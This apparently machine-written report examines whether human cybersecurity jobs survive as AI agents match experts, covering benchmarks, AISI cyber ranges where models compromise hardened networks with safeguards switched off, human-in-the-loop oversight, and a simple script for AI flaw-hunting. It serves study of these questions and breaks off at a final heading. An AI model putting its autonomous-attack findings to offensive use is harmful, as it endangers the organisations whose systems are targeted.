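# Whether human cybersecurity roles persist as AI approaches superhuman security capability

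## The question and how to decide it

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping computer systems under their owners' control when other people try to take it. Much of this work concerns vulnerabilities, flaws in software or its configuration that let someone do what the owner did not intend. Defenders look for these flaws, repair them, watch for anyone exploiting them, and decide which ones to leave unrepaired. Until recently, people did nearly all of this, using software as a tool. AI systems now find flaws and write repairs with little human help, and in some tests they match or outperform experts. If this continues, the question is which parts of defence people will still do, and which parts they should do.

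"Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at a stated task. Speed or low cost alone does not count. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard for "superintelligence", which it defines as AI that surpasses the best people across virtually all security disciplines and industries, with partial information and against opponents who adapt. An AI can be superhuman at reading code long before any system meets that standard, so whether human roles persist may well differ from one task to the next.

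### The path of one flaw

In an invented example, a regional hospital keeps its X-ray scans in a program bought from a vendor, which uses a free, open-source library to read image files. The library mishandles one unusual kind of file. A security researcher notices this and writes an exploit, in this case a doctored image that runs the sender's commands on any machine that opens it. The flaw is still a zero-day because the people responsible for fixing it do not know it exists. The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer, the programmer who looks after the library.

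The maintainer has to triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real and whether to handle it before other reports. Then the maintainer writes and tests a patch, the vendor builds it into a new version of the scan program, and both publish advisories. *Understanding CVD*, a guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure from CERT/CC, a US centre that handles such reports, lists five roles in this process: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer, and a coordinator who helps when several parties have to act together. One party can play several roles. A cloud provider is often both vendor and deployer, and CERT/CC has played all five at various times.

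None of this has protected the hospital yet. The patching guide from NIST, the US standards agency, says publication usually raises the risk because attackers are then more likely to write their own exploits. An analyst in the hospital's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, looks for signs that someone has already sent the doctored image. The IT staff work out which machines run the affected version, test the patch, install it and confirm that it took effect. The chief information security officer recommends one of the four responses NIST lists: accept the risk, mitigate it (by patching or isolating the vulnerable machines), transfer some of it to an insurer or service provider, or avoid it by removing the software. The head of radiology has to agree to the downtime. The board decides how much risk the hospital will carry overall and answers for the result.

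Patches often wait at this stage for reasons that have little to do with their quality. There may be no outage window until Sunday. The vendor may have stopped supporting the product, so no patch will come. Makers of safety-related equipment may insist on lengthy certification first, and a customer who installs a patch without the maker's approval can void the warranty. NIST also describes a persistent divide between business owners, who may see patching as lost productivity, and the people who manage security. A hospital that makes no decision accepts the risk of the software it runs by default, as any organisation does.

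### Tasks, functions, roles and jobs

The US government has a standard vocabulary for this work. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as an activity directed toward an organisation's objectives, and a work role as a grouping of work for which someone is responsible or accountable. NIST's *NICE Framework Components* (2025) lists 942 tasks. A job is one post with one employer, and it can contain several roles or only part of one, according to NIST's *Occupations, Jobs, and Work Roles*. This report adds the term "defensive function" for a piece of security work with its own purpose, such as triage or accepting a risk, whoever performs it.

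The hospital's night analyst shows why the distinction matters. She reads alerts, discards the false ones, gathers details on the rest and, perhaps twice a year, decides whether to cut a ward's computers off the network while patients depend on them. Suppose an AI learns to do everything except make that last decision, and the hospital closes her post. The decision then passes to the duty manager, who has no security title. Her job is gone, but a human still performs that function. The title "security analyst" can also survive long after a machine has taken over the work it used to describe.

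A list of automated tasks also isn't enough to predict what the remaining jobs will look like. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build an economic model in which employers redraw the boundaries of jobs as AI improves. They find no general rule about whether jobs get broader or narrower. When AI absorbs steps, the remaining tasks take less skill, which makes it cheaper both to fill a broad job and to split the work among several people.

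### Four reasons a function might stay human

Someone who claims that triage, say, will stay with people could have any of four reasons in mind, and different evidence would overturn each.

**Performance.** Human roles may persist because people do the work better than AI. A fair comparison on real systems, against real opponents, would rule out this reason if AI working alone did as well as both the best people and a person and an AI working together. If the pair did better than the AI alone, the person would still be adding something.

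This reason can fail even while people remain better. Demirer and colleagues treat work as a sequence of steps, in which AI can perform a chain of neighbouring steps and a person checks only the final output. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI takes the middle three steps, and the data scientist checks only the draft. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, so the only drawback of adding a step is some loss of reliability. Giving that step to a person instead would break the chain and add another check.

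A made-up security example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose triage by hand takes 60 minutes and is always right. An AI then writes the patch and a person spends 30 minutes checking it, for 90 minutes of human time in all. If the AI also does the triage but gets only 80 percent of cases right, and the whole chain has to run again whenever the check fails, expected human time falls to 30 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 minutes. Giving the triage to the AI therefore saves human time even though the AI is less accurate. This arithmetic optimistically assumes that the AI's patches are sound whenever its triage is right and that the checker catches every failure. Demirer and colleagues find in data on occupations and business processes generally that, as predicted, AI is more likely to perform a given step where it also performs the neighbouring ones.

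**Access.** Sometimes the AI could do the work but lacks the necessary password, permission, contract or physical presence. Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a March 2026 post, gives the example of routers and printers in every regional bank and hospital chain, where patching requires someone to drive out and press a button. A lack of authority can be just as hard to overcome. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay, describes a possible future in which customers use AI to repair a vendor's product without waiting for the vendor. Improving the AI's patches would not settle who is liable if a repair breaks something.

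Someone's decision usually removes an obstacle of this kind. An administrator grants the credentials, a manufacturer adds remote updates, or the hospital moves to a hosted service whose provider does the patching. That can take an afternoon, or it can take as long as an old scanner stays in use.

**Mandate.** Law, or a shared sense of who is entitled to decide, may require a person regardless of what AI can do. In its instructions for grading occupational tasks, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes work that people do more effectively, work that legal or institutional rules reserve for them, and work that loses its value if AI performs it. A hospital's apology to patients after a breach might fall in that last group. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, from the British AI security laboratory LASR, justifies human involvement in military uses on grounds of accountability,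 since someone must be responsible if the AI decides wrongly. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* applies similar reasoning between states. It proposes explicit thresholds at which a human has to step in, because an automated response can cross borders and escalate a conflict.

A legislature can end a mandate for human involvement by changing the rule. An insurer or vendor can weaken it by taking on the liability, and people may stop minding a machine doing the work. A mandate can also lose its effect without any of these changes. If a hospital's duty manager signs whatever the machine proposes, the hospital still meets the requirement on paper, but no person is performing the function.

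**Checking.** The AI itself may need oversight, because it can be wrong, an attacker can tamper with it, or it may pursue something other than what its operator asked for. A company could automate every other function and still want people for this one. The case for human checkers would fail if something else, such as an independent AI or a mathematical proof, checked more reliably than people do. It would also fail if people could not do the checking at all. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that human intuition may be insufficient to supervise systems that reason faster and more strategically than their supervisors. Oversight would then still be needed, but people could not provide it, which is a reason to limit what the AI may do rather than to hire supervisors.

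Claims about human roles often blur these reasons together. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, written from within a company that runs bug bounty programmes, argues that AI cannot decide alone what to fix first, because the choice rests on "human-owned context about what the business can least afford to lose". The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the claim is plausible. It can be read in three ways: perhaps people judge such things better, perhaps nobody has written the context down where an AI could read it, or perhaps only the owner is entitled to say what matters most. A few weeks of documentation would fix the second problem but not the third.

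### In, on and out of the loop

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) defines three levels of human involvement in security actions. With a person *in* the loop, the machine prepares each action and waits for approval. At the hospital, the duty manager might approve every disconnection. With a person *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself within limits the person set in advance, and only where the action is reversible and its consequences are bounded. The person can veto or halt it in real time and audits a sample of actions afterwards. The hospital's AI might have standing permission to isolate office laptops but never ward machines, while an analyst watches. With people *out* of the loop, the machine acts and they learn about it later or never. The hospital's staff might learn of a disconnection days after it happened.

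Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. LASR's "human in the loop" covers supervising, intervening and overriding, so a product with that label may leave its operator on the loop. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) expresses human involvement as H = 1 − A, where A is the system's autonomy. The formula leaves out the choice of limits, which takes a person on the loop a good deal of work before the machine acts. The same paper puts its most senior analysts out of the loop but still assigns them threat hunting and oversight of the AI.

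### What comparative advantage does and does not secure

Another argument, from economics, is that people could keep working even if AI became better at everything, because of comparative advantage, meaning what someone does best relative to the other things they could be doing. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* imagines one unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. The post gives no figure for her next-best work, so this report assumes $50. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does her next-best work, the total is $1,050. The first arrangement produces more, so the doctor keeps seeing patients even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

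The result depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose more becomes available, and the best use of the next unit outside medicine is worth only $500. Using the unit there and leaving the doctor in place yields $700 in total. Using it for the appointment and moving her to the $50 work yields $1,050. She still has a comparative advantage in something, as everyone always does, but she has lost the role, and her work is now worth $50 instead of $200.

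Her pay has a ceiling as well. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can in principle perform all valuable work, and finds that in the long run wages cannot exceed

W = A × C,

where A is what a unit of computing power adds to output and C is the computing power needed to replicate the worker's skill. The doctor's $200 of medicine is a fifth of what one unit can do. At $500 a unit, anyone can buy the same medicine for $100, and nobody needs to pay her more.

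Restrepo also explains why essential work would not stay reserved for people. If only people did it, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, which would hold back the whole economy, so computing power goes to it too. His possible examples include national security and policing, and defending computers seems similar. He does not predict mass unemployment. People may still work alongside the machines, and total wages in the model end up at least as high as before. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is gloomier because AI workers could multiply much faster than the physical capital that all workers need. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points to the fall in the number of horses after cars arrived to argue that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Noahpinion agrees that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed,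 and that they depend on some limit that constrains AI but not people.

Comparative advantage gives some reason to expect that people will find work, but very little reason to expect that the work will be triaging security reports. A doctor who is a fifth as good as the AI still helps patients somewhat, but a triage analyst who is a fifth as good may provide almost no protection if attackers get in through the one report she misjudged.

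### Three positions

Some forecasters expect most roles to disappear, as Ptacek does for human vulnerability research. Others, including Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, expect people to move from doing the work to supervising it. A third view is that a small core of accountable people will remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, describes people as verifiers of last resort because unverified machine output can create liability, but it calls the human advantage precarious.

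These positions conflict less than they seem to. Most roles could disappear while a small accountable core remains. The supervision forecast is the most demanding of the three, because it holds only if people can check systems that outperform them. An accountable core can persist simply because rules require it, even if the people in it understand very little of what they sign.

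## Testing whether AI outperforms security experts

To test whether people still do a piece of security work better than AI, an evaluator can give both the same work and compare the results. The evaluator has to choose the task, the people who represent human skill, the AI's budget, the defences it faces and the help it gets, and any of these choices can change who wins.

### One table, three speeds

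In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the speed of Cybersecurity AI (CAI) with that of human experts. CAI is a set of AI agents, meaning language models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The test used 54 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems to recover hidden secrets. Across the whole set, CAI was 11 times as fast as the people. The figure of 3,600 times in the paper's abstract comes from particular tasks.

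| Category | CAI | People | People's time ÷ CAI's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forensics | 7 min | 4 days 16 h | 938 |
| Reverse engineering | 9 min | 4 days 20 h | 774 |
| Robotics | 7 min | 3 days 12 h | 741 |
| Web | 9 min | 8 h 41 min | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | 28 min | 10 h 39 min | 23 |
| Binary exploitation | 27 h 36 min | 21 h 30 min | 0.8 |
| Cryptography | 2 h 39 min | 1 h 15 min | 0.5 |
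| All categories | 31 h | 355 h | 11 |
| All except the top three rows | 31 h | 42 h | 1.4 |

The last row follows from the others by subtraction. Forensics, robotics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) account for 88 percent of the human time. On the remaining puzzles, people took only about 1.4 times as long as CAI, and they were faster at cryptography and binary exploitation (taking control of a program through its memory errors). So the overall ratio of 11 depends mostly on which puzzles the researchers included.

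The human times also look odd. People spent 237 hours in total on the challenges rated "very easy" and about three hours on those rated "insane". Even if the set contains more easy challenges, it's hard to believe that experts worked on them for that long. Some of those hours probably passed with a contest clock running and nobody working. The cost comparison, $109 for CAI against $17,218 for people, has the same weakness because the human cost is the same hours multiplied by a wage.

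Fifteen of the 17 authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes and sells the system. The table is also out of date, because newer models are much better at writing exploits, one of the two areas where people did better.

### What the tester decides

A model's score can depend heavily on which flaws it is tested on. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, but only 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The model may have read about the older flaws during training, or the new ones may be harder.

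A score well below 100 percent can also understate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports an estimate from the benchmark's developers that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited in the required way. On that estimate, Astra exploited about two thirds of the flaws it could have. SecurityWeek reports that during OpenAI's test on recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found two zero-days that it had not been asked to find.

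Human baselines are less reliable than they look. Researchers often use the time the first team took to solve a contest puzzle as the human baseline. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, concedes that this is the fastest time in a whole group and that a typical expert would be slower. Teams also work on several puzzles in parallel or one after another, so the elapsed time doesn't measure how much work went into any one of them. Even careful estimates can change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that one of its simulated attacks required 14 hours of expert work and later raised the estimate to 20.

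The AI's budget is usually a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the testing company Irregular raised the usual caps and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so a test with a low cap can understate a model's ability.

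Using more tokens costs more money, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a $10 run succeeds one time in 20 and a longer $40 run succeeds one time in four, a success costs $200 with short runs and $160 with long ones. Past some point, the cost per success rises again because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI's average run cost about $10.

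A model's harness, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, can matter as much as the model itself. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the US contractor set the models to break into a live network, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap harness then closed the gap. A ranking of the models without harnesses would have been of little use to a defender deciding which ones to worry about.

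Defences are easy to leave out of a test because they are expensive to simulate. But a test without defenders doesn't measure how well an attacker avoids detection, a skill in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 52 percent on avoiding detection, up from 51 for its predecessor. It scored 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent.

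### AISI's time horizons

A cyber time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of expert working time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates it from a suite of narrow tasks, each testing one kind of skill, such as web exploitation. To determine how long an expert would need for each task, AISI timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and calculated the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

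To measure the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the growth in horizons over a year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

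Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above even the faster curve. AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from them because it couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. It was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure such models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt despite the cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

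Other groups' data show similar doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates 4.2 months from data on software engineering tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit. AISI's estimate from its own pre-Mythos data stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The upward trend is about as well supported as anything in this field, but the exact length of the horizon is less certain because so few people have attempted the longest tasks.

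A time horizon shows how much expert labour an AI can replace at a stated reliability. At 80 percent, someone or something still has to notice the one failure in five. However long the horizon, it does not show that the AI is superhuman, because an AI that finishes a 12-hour task an expert can also finish has only matched the expert on that task.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Narrow tasks also don't test whether a model can combine skills. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The Last Ones, the range whose expert time estimate rose from 14 hours to 20, has 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to full control of it. In August 2024, the best model AISI tried completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. By February 2026, the best model averaged 9.8 steps with the same number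 of tokens.

Counting steps can overstate a model's progress. The best single run in that period completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent), but AISI estimated that those steps covered only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for all 32 (43 percent), because the later steps were harder.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of two test ranges, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved the other range, Cooling Tower, which is built around an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access.

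AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate zones for corporate staff, management and research, with single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the builders planted none in this one. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to recover the research zone's main administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

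AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that it had earlier posted the best result on an older range, The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Extrapolating from the older range would therefore have given wrong predictions for both Sol and its successors.

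GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

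Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78 percent, a perfect score would come up less than one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). It is still one network, though, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists a good many ways in which it was easier than a real one:

- The range had no security operations centre, human or AI, so nobody was there to respond during those 15 hours.
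- A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.
- AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines had patches only from before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the leftovers that real organisations accumulate.

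The last point could be read either way, since old forgotten machines usually help an attacker. The missing defenders matter more for the question of human roles, because Zero Energy shows that well-configured software did not stop these models but can't show whether an alert analyst, or an AI doing the analyst's job, would have. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", so testers evidently use "hardened" to mean quite different things.

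AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. With them on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. That refusal rate affects what a criminal could do with the public product this month, but it is little evidence of whether people are still better than the AI. Others may also have unguarded models soon, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts downloadable models four to seven months behind.

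### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it first to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Sceptics suspected the decision was marketing, partly because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the ability to find a vulnerability from the ability to develop an exploit for a known one.

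Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploit development. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Mythos Preview could often exploit a flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

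Only one of the fifteen benchmarks is explicitly about defence, and it tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks. An index like this can rise quickly and still be of little help to a hospital deciding who should read its security alerts.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the models, and Epoch points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had spent as much money looking.

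The cleanest test is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools, though one exceptionally well-checked program can't settle the matter. Epoch seems right that AI was already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, both of which save human time.

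### Contests between people and machines

Unlike most benchmarks, competitions have motivated experts working on the same problems at the same time. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, in which AI-augmented and human-only teams attempted the same challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI-augmented teams solved 3.2 times as much as the human-only teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times as much among the top 5 percent. The best AI-augmented teams worked three to four times faster, but only a human team finished all 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32.

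Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI took first place at the same event, capturing 41 of 45 flags and winning a $50,000 prize. The two accounts give very different impressions of who was ahead, but both can be true if CAI won among the AI entrants.

Human and AI competitors had become harder to separate by Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents with their own accounts. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours in 2024. Hack The Box doesn't claim to know why results improved, and the challenges and entrants also changed. The agents' accounts earned only 4.6 percent of the points, but that probably understates AI's contribution because people can also consult an AI while playing under their own names.

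In July 2026 an AI entered the final of Codegate, a large South Korean hacking contest, and placed 18th in the general division. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) presents this as a sign that AI has yet to overtake people, but the article also credits the winner's success to a strategy for combining several AI models. The AI therefore seems to have lost to people who were using AI themselves. This makes the result weaker evidence of human skill, though more interesting for the question of whether human roles will persist.

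These contests took place before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are poor evidence about the best AI of December 2026. But they do show that a general claim that AI had overtaken the best hackers was still premature in July.

### Does a person improve a stronger AI?

Even if AI overtakes the best experts at some task, a person might still improve its results. Chess is the best-known precedent. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any mixture of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their better method of working with the computers.

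The advantage people add to chess programs seems to have shrunk as the programs improved. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. The draws suggest that people have little left to add, though they don't prove that people add nothing, since both sides have a program. The comparison with security is limited because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a defender's AI may lack a full list of the machines it has to protect.

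*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were stronger, and to do worse when the AI was stronger. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better for tasks that involve creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before capable agents, and cover many fields besides security.

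A competent analyst can make an AI's results worse by overruling it. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 alerts into real and false and gets 950 right, and an analyst overrules it on 60 of them. If the AI was wrong about 20 of those 60, she corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 40, leaving 930 right. She improves the result only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules, although it errs on just 5 percent of alerts overall. To do that, she has to know where the AI is likely to fail, which is a different skill from being good at triage.

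So a study in which analysts with AI beat analysts without it doesn't answer the question. None of the contests above tested experts alone, an AI alone, and experts with that same AI on the same tasks. In Codegate, which comes closest, people with several AI models beat one AI working alone, but they may have had better models as well as better judgement.

Research on less skilled people suggests the opposite. RAND, a US research institute, gave novices and technically trained people the best chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to work on hard CTF challenges. Most of the difficulty remained, even for participants with some security background. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users with no expertise can now solve all of those challenges by handing them to an agent. The models have also improved since then, so the agents' independence may explain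 only part of the gain. But a person using an agent this way contributes little beyond starting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra already had a 100 percent success rate on Zero Energy, so a human partner could not have raised it. A good partner might have saved time, since the fastest run took about a third as long as the median, and AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve results. People have more room to help where the AI still fails about half the time, as GPT-6 Astra does at evasion. But the most valuable human contribution demonstrated in 2026, both at Codegate and in Booz Allen's test, was a good way of organising the models. Once someone has built that into a harness, others can use it without the person who worked it out.

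## Finding and exploiting flaws

A vulnerability researcher chooses a target, searches it for flaws, confirms that a suspected flaw is real, judges how serious it is and tells whoever can fix it. AI now does much of the work at each step, though people still contribute more to some steps than to others.

### From target to disclosure

Choosing a target mattered a great deal when expert time was scarce. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding flaws for a living, recalls in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that the best exploit developers used to study how programs draw fonts. Font code processes data that strangers supply, and mastering it gave them a way into web browsers, which were valuable and prestigious targets. The hospital's image library also processes strangers' files, but few experts would have spent months on it. An AI company can be less selective. Anthropic's May update,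 *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also offers approved customers a tool that maps a program and ranks the parts most worth attacking.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described to Ptacek a method for finding flaws that is simple enough to program in 15 minutes. A script prompts the model to look for an exploitable flaw starting from one source file, then repeats this for every other file. Changing the starting file keeps the model from following the same path each time. Carlini's team had already used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 500 validated, high-severity flaws.

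Carlini checks each finding by giving the report back to the model as if an outsider had sent it and asking whether the flaw is really exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of this process at almost 100 percent. Human reviewers found a lower rate for Mythos Preview, confirming 1,587 (90.6 percent) of the 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms did most of this review. The internet company Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs with the model, considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's update gives neither rate.

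Even one in eleven is a large improvement. In *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, Jericho describes asking ChatGPT a couple of years earlier to find a simple kind of web flaw in a program. Every flaw it reported was made up, and it placed them in files that did not exist.

Models are less reliable at judging severity. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws (62.4 percent) were high or critical, so they downgraded 31 percent of the real ones. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reported much closer agreement in April, when human validators matched the model's rating exactly in 89 percent of 198 reports and came within one level in 98 percent. The May figure covers only flaws that the model rated as serious, so it can reveal overrating but not underrating. It still seems the better guide, because the sample is larger and outside firms did most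 of the work. Neither figure shows how often two human experts would agree, so it's hard to tell whether the model is worse than an ordinary reviewer.

Disclosure still takes a lot of human effort. Anthropic or one of the firms reproduces the flaw, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainer. By late May, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 serious flaws and had another 827 confirmed and waiting to be disclosed. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Others asked for the findings without human vetting, and Anthropic sent them 1,129, which they then had to check themselves.

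### Ptacek's argument

In March 2026, Ptacek predicted that within a few months a substantial share of high-impact vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would be done by pointing an AI agent at source code and asking it to find zero-days.

He thinks the scarcity of expert attention protected software about as much as good engineering did. The few people who could write advanced exploits went after browsers and phones because those paid best. Databases, routers and printers were often easier to attack, but they weren't worth an elite researcher's time. If AI makes expert attention abundant, attackers can pursue all of these targets. This is a good reason to expect more attacks and more discovered flaws, but it doesn't by itself imply that human researchers will have nothing to do.

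He then argues that models already contain the raw material, namely the documented classes of bug and an enormous amount of knowledge about how pieces of software connect. His example is a flaw found about a dozen years ago in Rails, a framework for building websites. Someone noticed that three obscure features could together give a visitor control of the server, which left websites everywhere in trouble for weeks. A model trained on public code has all three facts, and someone only has to ask it whether an anonymous visitor could take control. This works only for knowledge that somebody has written down.

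Exploits are also easy to test because they either work or don't, so an agent can learn from its failures without a person judging each attempt. Testing is less conclusive for flaws that depend on what the owner intended. If a hospital's booking system lets a receptionist see every patient's appointments, running an exploit won't show whether that is a serious privacy flaw or simply how the hospital works.

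Finally, an agent doesn't get bored and will keep searching for as long as someone pays. This can be expensive, and two cryptographic discoveries described below cost $100,000 each. But a company can pay for a thousand searches at once more easily than it can hire a thousand experts.

Ptacek estimates that researchers have spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles", which AI can now solve. Taken literally, his estimate implies that AI would make each researcher up to five times as productive. Most human research would disappear only if AI also did a good part of the remaining 20 percent, or if demand for research grew much less than supply.

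### The forecast by December 2026

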